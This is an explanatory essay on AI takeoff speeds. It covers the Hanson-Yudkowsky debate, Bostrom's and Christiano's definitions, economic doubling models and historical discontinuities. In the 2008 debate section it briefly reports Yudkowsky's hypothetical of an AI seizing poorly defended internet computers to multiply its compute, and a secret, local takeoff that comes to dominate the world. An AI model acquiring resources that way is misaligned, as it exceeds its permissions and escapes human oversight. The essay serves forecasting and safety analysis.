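# Slow and Fast AI Takeoff: What the Distinction Means and Why It Is Often Drawn Badly

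## What an AI takeoff is and where "slow" and "fast" came from

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. People who forecast it usually call it slow or fast. Both labels date from a time when no AI system came near human ability at general work, and writers have since used them to describe several different properties of a takeoff.

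Most accounts put artificial general intelligence, or AGI, near the start of a takeoff. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though authors differ on exactly how capable it must be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that, in many different fields, do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. The expert surveys it reviews use a stricter definition, under which machines must outperform humans at every task. Superintelligence, at the far end of a takeoff, is AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

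Forecasters call their estimates of when AI will reach some milestone "timelines". These are separate from estimates of how long a takeoff will last once it begins. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence fifteen years later has short timelines but expects a long takeoff. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and superintelligence a week later has long timelines and expects a short takeoff.

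### Good's argument

Most talk of takeoff is based on a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does the next round. As early as 1951, Alan Turing expected that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the feedback loop in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".

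One paragraph of that paper became the standard statement of the idea, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later opened his own technical report on the subject with it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good favoured building it. According to organism.earth's page of quotations from him, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine.

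Good's premises imply that each machine can design a better one, but not how quickly. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor. If every later generation takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite sequence finishes within two years. If every generation takes a full year, ten of them take ten years. If the problem gets harder faster than the machines get better, so that each generation takes twice as long as the last, the tenth alone takes 512 years, which is too slow to call an explosion. All three cases fit the premises. The speed depends on how quickly the next improvement gets harder compared with how quickly the designer gets better, and Good did not estimate that.

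### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the missing estimate for years. In September 1998 Hanson asked on a mailing list what Yudkowsky's superfast growth figures were based on, if not analogy with other growth processes. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that he had designed the thing and was explaining how he thought it would work. Their exchange ten years later on the blog Overcoming Bias settled the vocabulary. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts, with some later additions, in more than seven hundred pages.

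The question was whether to expect a "hard takeoff", which the participants also called "FOOM". AISafety.info defines a hard takeoff as a transition to superintelligence that happens quickly and suddenly, and a soft takeoff as its opposite. The LessWrong forum's reference entry, *AI takeoff*, describes a hard takeoff as lasting minutes, days or months, and as local, meaning that the takeoff happens in one place while the rest of the world stays much as it was. The term therefore combines separate claims, since someone could accept that the transition will be quick but deny that it will be sudden, or accept both but deny that it will be local.

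In the 2008 post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky used bonds to illustrate the feedback loop in AI self-improvement. An investor who holds a fixed investment and spends the interest collects returns that add up linearly, y = mt. An investor who uses the returns to buy more bonds has growth in proportion to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that human knowledge had already grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. If the mind doing the thinking also improved, the process should either fizzle out or accelerate explosively. A takeoff at a pace comfortable for people would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength throughout. Yudkowsky called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought AI was unlikely to pass through it.

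He also described boosts that don't require recursion. In one example, an AI is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many, and has 10,000 times the computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement will also run on the additional computers.

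One commenter objected that m in the equation can take any value, so the equation contains no keyhole and doesn't separate fast from slow. This is plainly right for the simple equation, where the quantity doubles about every seven years if m is 0.1 per year and every 25 days if m is 10. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint by arguing that human timescales occupy a small part of the range of possible speeds, so a process with no particular connection to human life will probably run at a speed outside that part. Another commenter replied that there is a connection, at least at the start, because people do the early work on the AI and build its parts. That reply has held up fairly well. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives much the same reason for doubting an overnight explosion: experiments and training runs still take time.

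Hanson objected mostly to the idea that a takeoff would be local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his book's description of the scenario he doubted, in which a single AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and one big innovation carries them past everyone. He had earlier imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to secretly improve a set of tools using those same tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having become radically productive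 even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Engelbart is only one case, and his tools didn't do the thinking themselves, as the AI that concerned Yudkowsky would. Still, Hanson seems right about who bears the burden of proof, because a feedback loop that runs through a whole industry gives no single firm a runaway lead.

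Hanson did expect very fast growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he extrapolated from earlier accelerations. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Under industry, world output doubled about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. If machines that could do most human mental work brought another jump of that size, Hanson wrote, the economy would double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months, so his range is somewhat faster than the factors imply. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution had, the economy would be doubling annually within three years after growth first clearly departed from normal, and within two more years it might have grown a millionfold.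 He made a similar projection in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, adding that the new era might last only a year or so before something else replaced it.

So Hanson, whom people remember as the gradualist, foresaw the largest economic change in history within about five years. He differed from Yudkowsky over where it would happen. Hanson expected it across a whole economy of machine workers, probably software copies of scanned human brains, and his forecast did not require those workers to be smarter than people.

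Toward the end of the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky nearly recognised that speed was not their main disagreement. Yudkowsky had earlier said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades. On 10 December 2008 Hanson summarised the claim as one AI growing from unimportant to world-dominating within roughly a week, which he put at an increase of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky said this did not sound right, because he expected the AI to take some number of years to reach a critical point and only then to grow rapidly. The next day he wrote that the core argument did not require a week and would hold equally well for a FOOM lasting two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that this would still be a local event, and that keeping a project secure for two years is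 difficult but hardly unheard of. By then they were disagreeing about whether outsiders would be able to see the AI growing, but they did not take the discussion further.

### Bostrom's three durations

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the labels time ranges, measured from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

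Bostrom also named the quantity missing from Good's argument "recalcitrance", which measures how little a given amount of work improves a system. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence changes equals optimization power, the work that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power grows as the AI takes over its own development, but if recalcitrance grows in proportion, the rate does not change. The equation is more a way of organising the argument than a forecast, because nobody has a unit for either term.

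The three labels concern duration only. A nine-month takeoff is moderate if ability climbs evenly every week, and it is equally moderate if ability sits still for most of that time and leaps on the last day. It is moderate whether one laboratory or the whole economy goes through it. Most of what "hard takeoff" had meant in 2008 has no place in the scheme. (There are gaps, too. Three weeks is longer than days and shorter than months.)

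Measuring how long a takeoff lasts also requires a start date and an end date, and both are hard to fix. Computers have beaten people at particular kinds of thinking for decades, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why the takeoff hadn't already started. A stricter starting point, such as "human-level" AI, can still be read in very different ways. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Forecasts have changed since then, but the 69-year gap between these two reasonable readings is longer than any fast or moderate takeoff in Bostrom's scheme, and as long as some slow ones.

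The end of a takeoff is no better defined. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, offered two possible endpoints: AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The second could come years after the first. They also changed what the labels meant, calling a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades.

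### Why the answer seemed to matter

People argued about this because they thought the speed of takeoff would determine how much time there was to notice problems and respond. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the reasoning. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test how AIs slightly below human level behave, and governments have time to get involved. In a fast takeoff there is little warning, so any theory needed to make the AI safe has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. Whoever has the first such AI controls the process. Bostrom wrote of the fast case that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", as quoted in a blogger's chapter summary titled *Superintelligence* (2020).

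The answer therefore affected what to work on now. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* gives this as a main reason the question mattered to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Someone who expected takeoff to take hours would try to solve the technical problem in advance, while someone who expected it to take decades could put more effort into institutions and policy. Most people also came to see slow takeoff as safer. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* agrees on balance, but says the case is not clear-cut.

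All of this assumes, as Bostrom does, that "slow" means there is time, but other writers use the word for much shorter takeoffs. Yudkowsky in 2008 was willing to count a two-year takeoff as a FOOM, Bostrom would have called it moderate, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it slow. Current usage leans toward the last of these. 80,000 Hours reports that few people now think an overnight explosion is plausible, and that the serious worry is a leap over a matter of months. Paul Christiano, the researcher who succeeded Hanson as the best-known defender of the gradual view, defines "slow" by the growth of world output, and his slow takeoff eventually becomes very fast. Many others use "slow" for a passage from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in a few years or less. Bostrom would not have called any of these takeoffs slow, nor Hanson's, which takes five years. Unless many careful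 people are misusing the word, "slow" is no longer a measure of time.

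## Slow and fast defined by the growth of the world economy

Christiano gave his definition in *Takeoff speeds*, a February 2018 post on his blog The Sideways View. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, he wrote, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. World output is the total value of what all countries produce, adjusted for inflation. Christiano chose it because he thought it was a good indicator of the other things powerful AI would change, including military strength.

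At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Doubling in eight years takes 9% a year, in four years 19%, in two years 41%, and in one year 100%. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) puts the fastest growth in history at about 5.9% a year, in parts of the 1950s and 1960s, a rate that doubles output in roughly 12 years. So what Christiano calls a slow takeoff includes four years of growth about three times as fast as the world has ever sustained, which hardly anyone would guess from the word "slow".

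### Which doubling comes first

The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. If the two could overlap, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because output normally also doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling.

Read that way, the definition specifies the order of two events but not the time between them. If output doubles between 2030 and 2034 and doubles again by 2035, the takeoff is slow. It is still slow if the one-year doubling doesn't come until 2090. A fast takeoff can also take a very long time. Suppose the economy grew by 15% a year, well above any rate on record, for fifty years. It would end up about a thousand times as large, but it would never double within four years, because four years at 15% add only 75%. If growth then jumped to 100% a year, the takeoff would be fast.

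Hanson's forecast from the previous section could count as either slow or fast, depending on how the acceleration is spread over the years. He thought the economy might be doubling annually within three years of growth first departing from normal. If the first one-year doubling starts three years after the departure, the four years before it include one ordinary year, so growth in the other three has to average about 25% for the takeoff to be slow.

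A third possibility is that the one-year doubling never comes. Matthew Barnett calls this "no takeoff" in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. He describes it as the belief that growth will not accelerate to a very high level after AI is developed, with perhaps 30% in one year as the threshold, and names the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of takeoff. Barnett adds that someone can believe in "no takeoff" and still expect people to build superintelligent computers. His threshold doesn't quite match Christiano's definition, since an economy that grew by 50% a year indefinitely would pass 30% without ever doubling in a year.

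Yudkowsky's expectation fits this scheme badly. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that in his main scenario growth stays at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a doubling of output, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, which makes the takeoff fast. If output requires an economy with people in it, no one-year doubling ever happens, and the most violent takeoff anyone in the debate has proposed falls into the same category as the view that growth will not change much.

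Leaving out the third outcome also makes forecasts hard to interpret. The forecasting site Metaculus turned both parts of Christiano's definition into questions, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) and *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). Forecasters have given a 57% chance that the four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling and a 61% chance that the eight-year doubling comes before the two-year doubling. On a separate question, they have given only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050, when the other questions are due to resolve. Read as unconditional probabilities, the 57% and 43% are inconsistent, because a four-year doubling can't come first without happening. This may be partly because different people answered the different questions, but it seems likely that many of those behind the 57% forecast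 were assuming some kind of takeoff.

### A model with a single growth rate

The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raised a different objection to the definition. AI could improve steadily while remaining a tiny part of the economy, then overtake everything else shortly after it became noticeable. The technology would have developed slowly, but measured output would show a fast takeoff. Christiano replied with a model simple enough to work through by hand.

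Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output, *a*, grows by a factor of *g* every year, total output is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ga* a year from now. The first one-year doubling therefore starts when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling starts when *a* = 1 and AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier *a* was 1/81, so total output has grown from 1.012 to 2, a factor of 1.98. This is just short of a doubling, so the case is almost exactly on the border between slow and fast. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts when *a* is only 0.125. The whole economy has grown by about 12% over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast by a wide margin.

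| Years from the start of the one-year doubling | Total output, AI tripling yearly | Growth in the past year | Total output, AI growing tenfold yearly | Growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.037 | 2.4% | 1.0001 | 0.01% |
| −2 | 1.111 | 7.1% | 1.001 | 0.1% |
| −1 | 1.333 | 20% | 1.013 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 2.000 | 50% | 1.125 | 11% |
| +1 | 4.000 | 100% | 2.250 | 100% |

In both cases AI output follows a smooth exponential curve, with no breakthrough or change of pace. The tenfold case is fast only because AI goes from negligible to dominant in less than the four-year window. A takeoff can therefore be fast by this definition without anything sudden happening inside a laboratory.

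The exact border is at a growth factor of about 2.97, which Christiano rounded to 3. He also noted that human output would be growing, which makes the tripling case a slow takeoff. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output rises about 2.19 times in the four years before the one-year doubling starts, and the border moves up to about 3.2.

The model gives an odd result when AI output grows by less than a factor of 2 each year. If AI output grows by 90% a year, growth in total output climbs toward 90% but never reaches it. The economy never doubles within a year, so strictly there is no fast takeoff, even though after a few decades the economy would be millions of times its original size.

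Christiano introduced the eight-year and two-year doublings with "similarly", and the Metaculus forecasters gave them nearly the same odds as the four-year and one-year pair. In this model, though, the two pairs can classify the same takeoff differently. By the eight-year and two-year test, a takeoff is slow only if AI output grows by less than a factor of about 1.72 a year. If AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, total output grows by a factor of 2.85 in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is clearly slow by the four-year and one-year test. But total output grows by only 24% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling, so the same takeoff is fast by the other test. No constant growth factor produces both an eight-year doubling before a two-year one and a four-year doubling before a one-year one, unless one accepts cases where the one-year doubling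 never arrives. For both to happen, AI's growth has to speed up, or something outside the model has to spread its effects over more years.

Christiano listed several things that could do the spreading. The main one is complementarity, which means that people and AIs produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Replacing 1 + *a* with (1 + √*a*)² in the model gives a sense of how much this matters. People alone still produce 1 and AI alone still produces *a*, but when *a* is 1, together they produce 4 instead of 2. If AI output triples yearly, the economy now quadruples in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The border between slow and fast moves from about threefold yearly growth in AI output to about 5.6-fold, so the tenfold case is still fast. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity, the limited length of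 the tasks AI can handle, would by itself make the takeoff unambiguously slow. Another participant thought complementarity was low enough to ignore in practice, but said that changing their mind about this would make slow takeoff look likely.

He also expected shortages of computers and other capital to hold growth back, and thought investment in AI might be rising less quickly by the time it mattered. But AI workers might concentrate in AI research, where very few people work. Progress could then speed up once there were AIs equivalent to millions of human workers, long before there were billions. These effects don't obviously cancel out, and nobody has measured most of them.

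When he wrote *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano gave about 30% to a fast takeoff under his own definition. In the reply he raised this to 40–50%, with almost all of it in worlds close to the border between fast and slow. Over the same period, his probability that AI would skip the intermediate stages continued to fall, to below 10%. These changes are consistent because a takeoff can be fast under his definition without AI skipping those stages.

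### Past doublings

Christiano had also looked at how long earlier doublings of world output took, using De Long's figures. The first doubling after the year 1 took about 1,000 years. The next ones took roughly 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, with the 15-year doubling ending in 1975. No doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it, so a fast takeoff by the four-to-one standard would be a sharper acceleration than any of these.

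He sketched how the series might continue, with little confidence about the dates. In his illustration, the economy doubles in the ten years to 2035, then in the five years to 2040, the two years to 2042, the year to 2043, and the six months after that. Both pairs of doublings come in the right order because growth accelerates at every step, so this is a slow takeoff. The world economy would grow eightfold between 2040 and the middle of 2043.

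*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested the standard against a longer record. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, generalised Christiano's definition from four years and one year to any pair of intervals in the same ratio. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double and whether, before that doubling began, output had ever doubled in at most four times as long. It found two cases where output had not. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no sign of a doubling in the previous 24,000 years. AI Impacts was less sure of the second case because records from that period are sparse.

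By this standard the Industrial Revolution, the largest economic change of the past thousand years, was a slow takeoff, and only the changes around early farming and the first states were fast. Christiano had meant the factor of four to be steeper than any historical precedent. When someone pointed him to these results, he accepted that he had been wrong, though he suspected that better data would make the prehistoric accelerations look less steep.

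He has a good case about the data. The 1,000-year exception depends on De Long's estimate that output grew by a factor of 1.79 over the 4,000 years up to 4000 BC, which is close to a doubling. If output in 4000 BC was about 12% higher than De Long estimated, the exception disappears, and it is hard to believe that anyone knows the figure that precisely. De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For the period before 1820, he inferred income per person from the rate of population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Most of the population estimates he found agree closely, but he warned that this "does not mean that the estimates are correct", and one estimate for around 5000 BC is about eight times the others.

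Another weakness of the test is that an earlier doubling still counts if the world later loses part of the gain. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. AI Impacts does not count this as an exception, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 before it fell. By the same rule, if a boom doubled output over four years and then collapsed, any later AI takeoff would count as slow, however abrupt it was.

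### Which goods, and at what prices

All these calculations treat output as a single quantity. Statisticians compute that quantity by using prices to add up bread, haircuts, microchips and everything else, so the choice of prices can change the results.

Suppose an economy spends half its money on goods AI can make much more cheaply and half on goods it can barely affect. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, a basket of goods that used to cost $100 costs $55. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs slightly over $50. $100 then buys about 1.8 baskets in the first case and almost 2 in the second, so measured output is nearly the same even though the two AI systems are a thousandfold apart in what they can do. Measured output is therefore a poor basis for the definition if the purpose is to find out whether the world will already be very strange before the most powerful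 AI arrives.

New products cause a similar problem over long periods. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of current spending goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In his preferred series, he therefore multiplied growth since 1800 by four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. With this adjustment, world output grew about 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 rather than about 59-fold, a difference of two doublings. Christiano's list uses the series without the adjustment because he trusted it more for comparisons with the distant past.

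The discrepancy can be far larger for single products. William Nordhaus, the economist whose work prompted De Long's adjustment, traced the price of artificial light back to Babylonian times in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1994). He found that traditional price indexes understate growth in the output of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

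The usual measure of growth in real consumption averages the growth of each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. When a good becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, further growth in its quantity adds almost nothing to the average. The economist Philip Trammell argues that, with this measure, once there are self-replicating, general-purpose robots, prosperity could explode by anyone's definition without an explosion in GDP, or the other way around.

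AI may already be such a good. The newsletter Import AI describes a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, who put the American AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025. They estimate that, adjusted for quality, it was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Spending was rising by about 140% a year, or 2.4-fold, according to a summary by Global Advisors. In Christiano's simple model, a factor of 2.4 gives a slow takeoff and a factor of 27 gives a very fast one, even though both figures measure the same industry in the same country.

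The 27-fold figure is unsuitable for the model as it stands, because it values next year's AI output at this year's prices, which makes little sense when those prices are collapsing. World output is about $180 trillion, so $250 billion of AI output growing 27-fold would add about 3.6% to it within a year. That is more than the IMF expects the whole world economy to grow in 2026, and the first one-year doubling of world output would begin soon after. The same growth adds about 0.7% if it is weighted by AI's share of spending as that share changes through the year, and 0.2% if only the additional dollars spent are counted, so the range from 0.2% to 3.6% comes entirely from the choice of prices.

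Christiano conceded much of this in his reply. He thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast under some plausible ways of measuring output and slow under others, depending mostly on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. He suggested that the most charitable version of his claim would use the valuations of alien accountants who looked at Earth and worked out what everything on it would eventually be worth. On that measure, he considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely. The Metaculus questions will instead use ordinary estimates of gross world product.

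## What counts as a sudden jump, and the dispute over whether to expect one

An AI industry whose output grows tenfold every year produces a fast takeoff by Christiano's economic definition, even though its growth rate never changes. Forecasters who want to know whether AI will advance suddenly therefore need a separate measure of suddenness. They usually ask whether progress will be "continuous" or "discontinuous", but the mathematical meanings of these words don't help here.

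A mathematician calls a curve continuous if it has no breaks, and a curve can be extremely steep without having one. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−kt)), a common model of how a new technology catches on, climbs from 1% to 99% in 9.2/k units of time. That is about nine years if k is 1 per year and about nine seconds if k is 1 per second, and the curve is equally smooth in both cases. Records of AI progress can't show whether it is continuous, because they consist of separate points, one for each system tested, and anyone can draw an unbroken curve through them. So the claim that AI progress will be continuous, in this sense, doesn't rule out any takeoff, even one that lasts nine seconds.

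### Years ahead of trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last expanded in 2020) uses a more practical measure. The size of a jump is the number of years that the progress made in one step would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of trend.

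If the earlier growth was exponential, the calculation uses doublings. A score that had been doubling every year and then rises sixteenfold in one year has made four years of progress in that year, which puts it three years ahead of trend. If it had been doubling every thirty years, the same rise would put it 119 years ahead.

AI Impacts calls a step a moderate discontinuity if it is 10 to 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and a large one if it is at least 100 years ahead. A discontinuity is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

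These thresholds are very hard to reach in a field that already moves quickly. Where a score doubles every year, a moderate discontinuity requires it to rise about 2,000-fold in one year, and a large one requires a rise of more than 10^30. Sixteenfold progress in a year could transform an industry and still fall far short of the moderate threshold. The measure is therefore good for finding breaks with the past but a poor guide to how much a step matters, and a forecast that AI will have no large discontinuities does not rule out very disruptive jumps.

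### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts applied the measure to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead, ten of which caused large, robust discontinuities. Grace (2020) discusses these ten in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
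| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
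| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one jump of this kind. On average, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Some famous inventions did not cause a jump. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network known for its performance in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The ratings of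 the best chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 rating four years ahead of trend stands out.

Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire. Grace counted an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for these features and 0.7 for the other trends. This mildly supports the expectation that AI's overall usefulness will grow smoothly, since usefulness is a broad measure rather than a single feature. However, 15 of the 38 trends had sharply changed their growth rate, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is often the start of a faster trend.

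Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a sudden jump. But no plane could cross until its range reached some 1,600 miles. When one did cross, in 1919, it travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvements in aircraft speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

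The missile's jump came from a similar threshold, and Grace points out that people could have predicted it. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it travels at something like 7,000 knots. Anyone who saw rocket speeds climbing toward that figure could have worked out that the transatlantic record was about to jump. A smooth trend on one measure can therefore lead to a jump on another, and people who follow the first measure may see the jump coming.

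Several of the ten jumps also disappear if measured slightly differently. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable was a jump of two thousand years for short messages and possibly no progress for long ones. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve heading toward infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

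### One improvement on several measures

Suppose a task consists of 100 steps in a row, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). If its reliability per step rises to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who tests only the whole task will see a system that almost always fails become one that usually succeeds, even though its reliability on single steps rose by less than five percentage points.

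We can't decide between these two observers by counting years ahead of trend, because someone still has to choose which measure to plot. In the following table, the AI's error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on the 100-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% | 27 steps |
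| 3 | 1.25% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.625% | 53% | 111 steps |
| 5 | 0.3125% | 73% | 221 steps |

The same AI, improving at a steady pace, can be judged on trend, ahead of trend or slowing down, depending on the measure and the trend line. The length of task it can complete doubles every year, so it is never ahead of trend on that measure. Its success rate on the 100-step task rises by 0.6 percentage points in the first year and by 7.4 in the second. On a straight-line trend, the second year's gain equals about 12.5 years of progress, which puts it 11.5 years ahead and makes it a moderate discontinuity. On an exponential trend, the second year is a slowdown, because the success rate grew more than 200-fold in the first year and only 13-fold in the second.

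The arithmetic holds only if the AI never catches its own mistakes. If it gets 95% of steps right but fixes four-fifths of its mistakes, it is effectively 99% reliable per step. Learning to check its work would raise its success rate from 0.6% to 37%, even if it made as many mistakes as before.

Whether real work resembles a chain of 100 fragile steps is an empirical question. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (April 2026, revised July 2026), investigates it and contrasts two patterns. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at some group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it gets somewhat better at everything at once.

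The researchers took 6,648 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, choosing ones where a language model seemed likely to save time. They collected up to two realistic examples of each task, about 12,000 in total, and gave each example to five language models from a pool of 41. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

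Overall, the models succeeded 60% of the time, and making a task ten times as long lowered that by only 6.6 percentage points. If longer tasks were longer chains of steps, success should have collapsed as tasks got longer. Progress was also gradual. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. On tasks that take from five minutes to a day, it rose by about eight to ten percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from 2025 were better than earlier ones by about the same amount at every task length.

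In data from METR, a research group that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, mostly in software, success falls four times as steeply with task length as it does in the MIT data. Making a task ten times as long would cut a 60% success rate to about 34% at METR's rate, compared with 53% at the MIT rate. Mertens and colleagues checked whether METR's very short tasks or errors in their own estimates of task length could explain the difference, and concluded that neither could. They think the most likely reason is the type of work, since finding a subtle bug has a right answer in a way that most office writing does not.

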